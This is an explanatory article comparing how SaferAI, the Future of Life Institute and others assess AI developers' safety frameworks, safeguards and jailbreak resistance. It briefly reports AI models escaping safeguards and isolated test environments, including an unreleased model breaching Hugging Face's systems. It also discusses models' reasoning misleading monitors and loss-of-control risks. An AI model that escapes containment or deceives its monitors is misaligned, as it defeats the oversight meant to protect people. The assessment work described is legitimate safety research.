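# How independent assessments compare AI developers' safety frameworks and jailbreak resistance

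## Safety frameworks, safeguards and the organisations that assess them

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, measure, reduce and govern catastrophic risks from its models. These risks include help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. These companies also build safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Because each company writes its own framework and chooses its own safeguards, outside organisations have started to check both. Some grade the documents, some examine what the companies do, and some attack the models to test whether the safeguards work.

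### How a framework works

Most frameworks rest on if-then rules. The developer names a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, and says in advance what stronger protection a model will need once it gets there. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has such a rule for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it. For models at that level Anthropic undertakes to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections (the letters stand for AI Safety Level):

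- filters on the model's inputs and outputs, at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built for this purpose;
- access controls, so that only trusted users are exempt from the filters;
- red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately attacking it, along with payments to outsiders who report weaknesses;
- security controls against theft of the model itself.

Each threshold is based on a threat model, which describes a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe. The developer identifies the ability that would make that path possible and tests its models for it, usually before release and sometimes during training and after release. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a superficial test can make a dangerous model look harmless. If the model has reached the threshold, the protections must be in place before release, and many frameworks call for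 a halt if they are not ready. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's threshold for biology is nearly the same as Anthropic's but worded differently. As METR quotes it, OpenAI's "High" threshold is meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model at that level needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, which includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards while the model is still in development. Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful",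 so applying the thresholds depends heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the test results, which are often unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, describes how several developers in 2025 could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold and applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution.

### Who has published one

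METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed a voluntary pledge. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The signatories also agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they pledged not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Four more companies joined later.

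By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, listed six signatories that had not published one (01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) and noted that IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

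The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments in December 2024, in language close to that of the Seoul commitments. Signing a pledge has been a poor guide to whether a developer publishes a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu), and urged Mistral to publish one. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to supply one.

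Safety frameworks change quickly, so a grade applies only to the version the assessor read. Anthropic's is in its ninth version, but METR's December 2025 comparison used the fourth. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit the new laws, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

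### Jailbreaks and the layers of safeguards

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to comply with a harmful request its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks are possible because training a model to refuse does not reliably remove the underlying knowledge. A model trained on virology texts may retain that knowledge after it is trained to decline questions about weapons, and a jailbreak gets it to answer them anyway. Developers therefore use several safeguards, hoping that one will block what another misses.

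- Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests, through human feedback and through practice against known attacks.
- Input and output filters are separate classifiers that read the user's prompt and the model's answer, and block either if it looks dangerous.
- Monitoring of reasoning or internal signals means watching the model's written chain of thought, or the computations inside it, for signs of deception or harmful plans.
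- Account monitoring looks at how a user behaves over time, so that the developer can shut out people who keep seeking dangerous help.
- Restricted access reserves the most sensitive abilities for users whom the developer has vetted, such as researchers with a legitimate need.

Every layer has a known weakness. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so refusal training becomes what Bengio and colleagues call a "cat and mouse" game, in which attackers find a method, the developer patches it, and attackers look for another. Filters use extra computing power and have vulnerabilities of their own. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour, and a developer who trains a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning may teach it to mislead. Account monitoring can miss misuse whose individual parts look innocuous, and can block people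 doing useful safety research. Testers have to measure how much the layers achieve in combination, because this cannot be determined from the design alone.

Most of these layers also depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, then run it without the filters and monitoring or retrain it until it no longer refuses. Framework writers worry about theft for the same reason, since a thief who has the weights can do the same. For open-weight models, the remaining option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Bengio and colleagues consider filtering the training data promising for this purpose. They are less hopeful about "unlearning", which tries to suppress a dangerous ability after training, because researchers have so far struggled to make it robust.

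### Promises, practice and tested robustness

An assessor can judge what a company promises, what it does, or how well its deployed models withstand attack, and each requires different evidence. The promises are in the company's published framework. Evidence of what the company does comes from test reports, survey answers, leaks, and sometimes internal records that it agrees to open. Measuring robustness requires attacking the model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, separates the three in its index, with one domain for published frameworks, another for the risk assessments companies have carried out, and a third for demonstrated outcomes such as safety benchmark results.

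It would be convenient if one of these could stand in for the others. The record so far gives little reason to think so.

Some of the evidence on whether developers follow their safety frameworks comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page several lapses from its first year under the policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, and the lapses do look small. But outsiders know of them because Anthropic chose to disclose them, and part of its remedy was to relax the rule by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. Less information is available about other companies. When the Future of Life Institute checked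 the Seoul signatories for its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), it could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented their published frameworks. It rated Anthropic's as substantially implemented, based on Anthropic's own survey answers.

A company can also do more safety work than its published commitments suggest. Alibaba Cloud has no published framework, yet the Future of Life Institute credited it with safety work at two levels of the company and with better benchmark results than the reviewers expected. An assessor who read only frameworks would have given it no credit. The institute admits that its reliance on public information makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Bengio and colleagues find that outside checks on whether companies comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are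 recent and no standard external audit exists.

A company can build the filters it promised, hire red-teamers, fix the flaws they find, and still release a model that someone jailbreaks the following week. Anthropic acknowledges this in its rule on chemical and biological weapons. It expects to keep meeting its own standard in this area but says it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

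A strong red-teaming result covers only the attacks the testers tried, so a team that finds no jailbreak has not shown that none exists. The result also depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and how much access the developer allows. Even if no user could jailbreak a model, its developer might have weak security around the model's weights or poor control over the systems it runs internally. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Axios counts the breach among several cases in which developers' models escaped their safeguards and isolated test environments. Testing whether users can extract weapons advice from a released chatbot would not have revealed the risk of such a breach.

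### The assessors

Assessors differ in what they examine and in how closely they are tied to the companies. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute began asking companies to disclose any financial or governance ties to the outside evaluators they use. The organisations below are grouped by what they mainly assess, though a few assess more than one thing.

Promises:

- SaferAI, a nonprofit, scores the text of frameworks against criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power; the fullest account is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.
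- METR, also a nonprofit, sets the frameworks side by side and describes what they have in common, without scoring them.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a similar unscored description.

Practice:

- The Future of Life Institute convenes a panel of independent experts, who grade nine companies on practice as well as on promises and outcomes.
- AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rated how companies work to avert catastrophic risks; he last updated it in September 2025.
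- METR belongs here as well, because in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence on whether their own AI agents could cause harm inside the company.

Tested robustness:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks developers' safeguards, often before a model's release.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, does comparable work for the American government.
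- FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures how much effort it takes to break a model's defences.
- Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security, runs public contests in which people try to break models.
- Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes model rankings.
- Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, tracks risk levels across leading models on a public monitoring platform, whose second version it launched in July 2026, according to Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in *AI Safety in China*.

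## SaferAI's scoring of twelve published frameworks

The French nonprofit SaferAI first rated AI developers in 2024, based on everything they had published, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. Its July 2025 ratings, covered in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), considered only the developers' safety frameworks and used 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues applied those criteria to the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one under the Seoul commitments, and the highest score was 34%.

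### Risk tolerance and the indicators that follow from it

The researchers took their standard from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from older industries to advanced AI. Three of the researchers also co-wrote that paper. Under this standard, a company decides how much risk it will accept and then derives its other rules from that decision.

A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept. Ideally the company states it as a probability and a severity of harm, for example a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. A less precise statement gives a probability for a harm described in words, and the least precise only describes an outcome the company wants to prevent. A company that states no tolerance still accepts some level of risk, determined by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot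 tell what that level is or notice when it rises.

Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will contribute to a biological attack, so the company needs measurable proxies. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for how much risk a model poses, such as its score on a test of dangerous abilities. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well a protection works, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. If the model reaches the threshold set for a KRI, its protections must meet the threshold set for the corresponding KCI.

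Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company decides a model could help a novice make a weapon once it answers 60% of a set of laboratory questions correctly. The company might require that jailbreaks succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts on any such model. It would also have to explain, step by step, how an attack could unfold and why the remaining risk stays below its tolerance, with a margin for error. If it could not get the success rate below 1%, it would stop developing or deploying the model until it could.

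The capability thresholds in existing frameworks are KRI thresholds of a sort. SaferAI's standard goes further, because it calls for numbers on both sides of the pair and a link from the pair back to the tolerance. It covers three kinds of protection:

- Containment measures are security controls that keep people from stealing or leaking a model's weights, and keep the model from copying itself out.
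- Deployment measures are safeguards against misuse of a model that is in use, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring.
- An assurance process is a method for producing positive evidence that a model is safe, chiefly against loss of control. A company needs one when its tests can no longer show that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

### How the scoring works

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total.

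- Risk identification covers how a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the tolerance, the KRIs and KCIs, and what the company will do if it cannot meet a control threshold.
- Risk treatment covers the protections themselves and the monitoring that shows whether they still work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them and what the company discloses.

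Every criterion has a checklist. A researcher compares the framework's text with the checklist and gives one of seven marks:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial coverage, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderate coverage, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive and mature |
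| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The marks are closer together at the ends because the researchers wanted to distinguish complete silence from a passing mention.

Stelling and colleagues score only the text of each framework, and give three reasons for leaving out other documents. First, a report on one model records what the company did once, without committing it to do the same again. Similarly, Anthropic described an open-ended form of red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but nothing in its framework shows whether the practice continued. Second, larger companies publish more, which would tilt the comparison towards them. Third, model reports vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

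SaferAI scores firm wording, such as "we will", higher than discretionary wording, such as "we may consider". On certain criteria, a company can get full marks by bringing in independent evaluators, even if its own evaluations are weak.

OpenAI's mark of 16% for risk tolerance shows how the weights work. OpenAI got 50% for describing a tolerance in words, 10% for putting numbers on part of it and 0% for stating it as probability times severity. The average of these, 20%, counts for four fifths of the mark. The remaining fifth depends on how the company arrived at its tolerance, where OpenAI got zero.

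One researcher gave the first marks in three of the dimensions, and another gave them for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 marks (65 criteria for each of twelve companies) for consistency between companies. SaferAI published the supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each mark, so a company that disagrees can point to the sentence it thinks the researchers misread.

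### The scores

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
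| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Each overall score is the average of the four dimension scores. Anthropic's dimension scores total 137, so its average is 34.25, which rounds to 34%.

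The peer ceiling is the score a company would get, under the usual weights, if it matched the highest mark given on every criterion. It is 51%, nearly three times the median, so a typical company could improve greatly by copying commitments that others have already written down.

How much developers would gain by copying one another depends on the dimension. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Some AI developers have adopted the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had, but most have not. In risk analysis, the ceiling is 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry may not yet have invented good methods for it, in which case developers have none to copy.

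The ceiling is weaker evidence of what leading developers can do. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers consider the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). NVIDIA, for example, got the top mark for risk culture, 75%, partly because it committed to regular safety drills. The researchers acknowledge that companies outside the frontier may face less pressure to keep their promises, which would make ambitious promises easier to make.

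### What the frameworks leave out

Most companies watch two to four named areas of risk, usually including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. None describes a process for discovering dangers missing from its list, and no company scored above 10% on this. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". Meta does better after release because it holds workshops on possible threats and is prepared to add entirely new areas. However, its process starts only once a model can enable a threat scenario from beginning to end, which is late. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a workstream dedicated to spotting new categories of risk, so a developer can make such a commitment.

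Few companies explain why they leave a risk out, but Cohere does, at least partly. It excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves because, it says, research on these risks lacks mature methods and clear accounts of how harm would occur. Those gaps are a good reason to be cautious about estimates, but a weak reason not to examine the risks.

On tolerance, no company gives both a probability and a severity. xAI sets its level of harm at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company says how likely the harm would have to be before it held a model back. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining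 it, and says explicitly that it sets no acceptance criteria for misaligned models. Meta got the highest mark for tolerance, 22%, largely because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area.

#### No numerical threshold for jailbreaks

None of the twelve companies commits to a measurable level of jailbreak resistance. Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1% and a refusal rate above 99% as examples of levels that would have counted. The highest score for numerical thresholds on deployment measures was 10%.

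Some companies set a standard in words. OpenAI scored 75% for naming three goals: robustness against jailbreaks, monitoring that detects harmful use, and access restricted to vetted users. Anthropic scored 50% for its ASL-3 standard, under which people with realistic resources should be "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain seriously dangerous help. Meta scored 10% for aiming to reduce risk to "moderate levels", a term it does not define.

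Standards like these make it hard for an outsider who jailbreaks a model to show that the developer broke its own rules. Anthropic decides how unlikely "highly unlikely" is and how often an attacker must succeed to be getting help "consistently". A percentage would leave less to dispute, provided the company also specified the test used to measure it.

The overall scores barely reflect this gap. Multiplying out the weights shows that the criterion on numerical thresholds for deployment measures makes up about 0.85% of the total, so even flawless thresholds would add less than one percentage point to a company's score. Readers interested in jailbreaks will therefore learn little from SaferAI's ranking and more from the marks for that criterion.

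Companies also offer little evidence that their safeguards are good enough. The criteria would require a developer to show in advance, for instance by experiment, that a certain amount of refusal training achieves 99.9% jailbreak resistance. Six companies received the top score of 25%, mostly for committing to test their safeguards or re-evaluate models with the safeguards in place. Only OpenAI and G42 describe a process for outsiders to verify their safeguards, and both make it optional.

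#### Security, loss of control and oversight

Companies are more precise about security than about deployment measures. The highest score for containment measures is Amazon's 74%, while the highest for deployment measures is 40%. Amazon names the encryption standards it uses and checks some critical components with formal methods (mathematical verification). Security teams can draw on decades of practice in protecting computer systems, while developers of safeguards have no comparable body of practice. But xAI scored 0% for containment after stating only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and Naver also scored 0%.

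Protections against loss of control are the least developed, with a median score of 6%. Anthropic commits to developing an affirmative case that its models are safe but gives no plan for doing so. Google DeepMind describes ongoing research. OpenAI lists conditions that would make a misaligned model safe enough, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but gives no way to measure whether a model meets them. Perhaps nobody can do much better yet, but readers of these documents cannot tell whether the companies will be ready in time.

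Weak independent oversight is harder to excuse, because improving it requires no new science. In other high-risk industries, the people who assess a risk are separate from those who profit from taking it. The median score for having an executive risk officer is zero. Only Anthropic has a dedicated one, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who both approves decisions about models and oversees how the company carries out the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is meant to make the decisions or check them.

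OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory group that reviews test results and recommends what to do, but its leaders can decide without consulting the group. Only OpenAI and Naver give a board risk committee a clear role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Outside audits are somewhat more common. G42 promises one every year. Anthropic promises a review roughly once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked. No company promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Promises to pause are often discretionary too, and some have since weakened.

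### How much weight the scores can bear

A company can score highly with a poorly designed process. It could define a capability threshold in detail but set it too high to catch dangerous models, or promise an audit but hire an auditor without the expertise to do it. Stelling and colleagues raise both possibilities, and say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how the protections perform, which outsiders do not have. Some criteria partly address quality by requiring justification or proof, but the proof still has to appear in the framework.

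The scores also don't measure whether a company keeps its commitments or does more than it promises. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The researchers respond that they chose practices that companies should document publicly, and that accountability depends on the written commitment, especially since California can fine a developer for violating its own framework. This is a good reason to use the scores as a measure of accountability, but it gives less support to their conclusion that a low score probably means the framework describes inadequate risk management, because a short document may omit what the company does.

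The benchmark is also deliberately set higher than current frameworks can meet. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, often after accidents, while the first AI safety framework dates from 2023. Stelling and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries.

The methods for the most mathematical criteria remain unsettled. For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed five research traditions, compared two leading approaches and consulted 22 experts to produce an agenda of open questions about how to model AI risk quantitatively. Two of the SaferAI researchers who worked on the scoring co-wrote the paper. A zero for failing to state risk as probability times severity is therefore a much milder criticism than a zero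 for having no internal audit.

Companies can object that AI changes too fast for rigid promises. Anthropic argues on its policy page that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Stelling and colleagues accept that vague and changeable commitments may suit a document meant to help a company learn, but object to them in one meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. Although they do not say which purpose a framework should serve, their scoring favors accountability because discretionary wording always loses points.

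#### Judgement and small differences

The line between "partial" and "moderate" coverage is blurry, and two careful readers could disagree about it. The researchers' safeguards against this are several rounds of review and publication of their reasoning. An earlier set of scores gives some idea of how much the marks can move. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) covers five companies on nearly the same criteria with the same weights. These are its July 2025 scores for risk analysis and evaluation beside those in the later study:

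| Company | July 2025 | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 36% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 34% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 31% | 21% |
| xAI | 31% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% |

All five scores fell, yet Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the analysis. The drop may be partly due to stricter wording in the criteria, which first called for a tolerance for "most" risks and later for "all" risks.

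xAI's mark for setting a tolerance fell furthest, from 57% to 13%. In July 2025 it had received 50% for expressing its tolerance as severity times probability, the very thing that no company does in the later study. xAI rewrote its framework that August, which probably accounts for much of the change, but the new version also lacks a tolerance for loss of control, so the stricter wording would have cost it marks as well. Someone who wants to track a company's progress has to check whether the criteria changed along with the framework.

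Small differences between companies mean little for the same reason. Stelling and colleagues give G42's governance score as 38% in their main results and 42% in their discussion. Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is smaller than that four-point discrepancy, and rankings that assess more than the frameworks put Google DeepMind ahead. The gap between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% is too large to dismiss this way.

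The ranking also depends on the equal weighting of the four dimensions. An average of the other three dimensions, without governance, puts OpenAI first with 33%, followed by Anthropic with 29%, and Meta and Google DeepMind with 23% each. G42 drops from third place to fifth with 20%.

G42's position should be treated with extra caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. The researchers disclose this, but they mention no special arrangement for grading the company when they describe their method. Even without favouritism, the framework could easily do well on SaferAI's criteria, since the advice and the criteria presumably reflect the same ideas about good practice. G42 also helps set the peer ceiling, because it scored 90% for its management risk committee and the next best company scored 25%. Without that provision, the overall ceiling would fall by about one point, so the study's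 main finding about unused good practice would still hold.

### Newer versions of the frameworks

Anthropic's policy ranked first with 34%, but SaferAI scored version 2.2, from May 2025, which is no longer in force. Anthropic released a substantially different version on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Stelling and colleagues, who had finished their assessment by then, note that the new version drops the promise to pause unilaterally. They credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when they loosened their own commitments. Anthropic has since revised the policy again.

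The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing or updating fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But its reviewers found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions, which are among the main gaps SaferAI had identified. Anthropic's current rule for chemical and biological weapons still sets no success rate for jailbreaks. It compares the filters with the first ones Anthropic built, so outsiders can apply the standard only if they know how robust those first filters were.

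## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

Unlike SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute gives developers credit for safety work that their frameworks do not promise. It publishes its AI Safety Index, a report card on leading AI companies, about twice a year. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, in the Summer 2026 edition, published in July.

### How the institute made the index

The Future of Life Institute picked nine companies, mostly by how their models ranked on the Arena leaderboard in April 2026, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators, up to 3 June. An indicator is a single topic, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The indicators fall into six domains:

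- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company has carried out on its flagship model.
- Current Harms (9) covers benchmark results, protection of safeguards, watermarking, privacy, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the published policies, arranged under SaferAI's four dimensions and partly based on evidence that SaferAI supplied.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
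- Governance and Accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and how it treats employees who report problems.
- Information Sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary pledges and positions on regulation.

Most of the evidence is public. To fill gaps, the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey, nearly half of it about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI did not. The five companies that answered took the top five places. Companies that do more for safety may be more willing to answer questions about it, but the survey also let them report unpublished work, and answering it is one of the indicators.

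Seven reviewers graded the companies. Most are academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and one, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode. The institute gave them the evidence in grading sheets, with a scale for each domain. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A requires state-of-the-art tests and independent review, while an F means the company has made no credible assessment. Reviewers covered the domains they knew best and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so a reviewer could let one bad incident outweigh several good benchmark results.

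### The grades

The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The Future of Life Institute published these results:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
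| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

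The letter grades correspond to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and an F is 0. Anthropic's six grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, slightly below the published 2.66. The same calculation gives 2.10 for OpenAI, compared with a published 2.28, and 0.12 for Mistral, compared with 0.33. The result is below the published score for all nine companies, which suggests that the institute rounds down when it converts scores to letters.

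Rounding down would also explain a discrepancy in OpenAI's grade. The report's tables give OpenAI a C for its score of 2.28, but one sentence in the text gives it a C+. The score is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so it would become a C+ if rounded to the nearest grade and a C if rounded down. Similarly, xAI's 0.65 would be a D- if rounded to the nearest grade. The numerical scores are therefore a better guide than the letters, although the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

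Changing the weights of the domains would make little difference to the order of the top three companies, unlike in SaferAI's ranking. In every domain, Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's.

### Safety frameworks and the power to stop a release

The reviewers read newer frameworks than SaferAI did, including version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy and Meta's April 2026 framework. They found Anthropic's the most detailed and credited its risk tiers, threat modelling and plans for outside review. They also liked how Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. They credited Meta for its threat modelling, but its framework discloses no performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks.

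One of the main complaints was that thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. xAI has numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but it still got a D, and reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Its framework does not specify who decides whether to release a model, and xAI argues that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark reveals.

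Anthropic now has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers risks including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, in line with the definitions in recent American state laws. Its Responsible Scaling Policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for more extreme events, such as threats to human existence. A reader comparing Anthropic's risk tolerance with another company's has to check which document a figure comes from.

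Reviewers also looked for someone with the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its safety advisory group, though a board committee can reverse their decision. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves releases, and the framework does not specify what power the board has over them. The institute could not work out which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. Reviewers criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) leads with this change.

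Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a safety framework. All four have signed general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- instead of an F partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

### Who checks the companies' tests

In Risk Assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+. The institute says OpenAI leads, so the difference must be too small to change the grade. These companies describe their tests for dangerous abilities in some detail. They often test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which aren't trained to refuse, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research. xAI published no data on Grok 4.1's ability to do AI research. Meta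 was behind the leaders with a D+. It had run more internal and external tests, but none for manipulation. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral gave reviewers almost nothing to grade.

The institute's grading sheet lists independent review as "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, including the leaders. In an independent review, outsiders check whether a company ran its own tests correctly and interpreted the results fairly. The institute distinguishes this from external testing, in which outsiders run their own tests on a model. Without independent review, the public has to trust a developer's own account of how dangerous its model is, even though an alarming result could force the developer to delay a release.

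External testing is more common. The British and American government institutes and several private groups tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, and Google DeepMind and Meta also hired outside testers. Anthropic gave the British institute early versions of Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had not commissioned any external testing.

These arrangements limit the testers' independence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer to pay outside testers, though they say payment does not depend on the findings. Both have the final say over what their own published reports include about the results. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish what they find before release. For each company, the longest continuous access any tester got was between two and three weeks. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after its staff had been using the model widely,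 too late to prevent any harm from that use.

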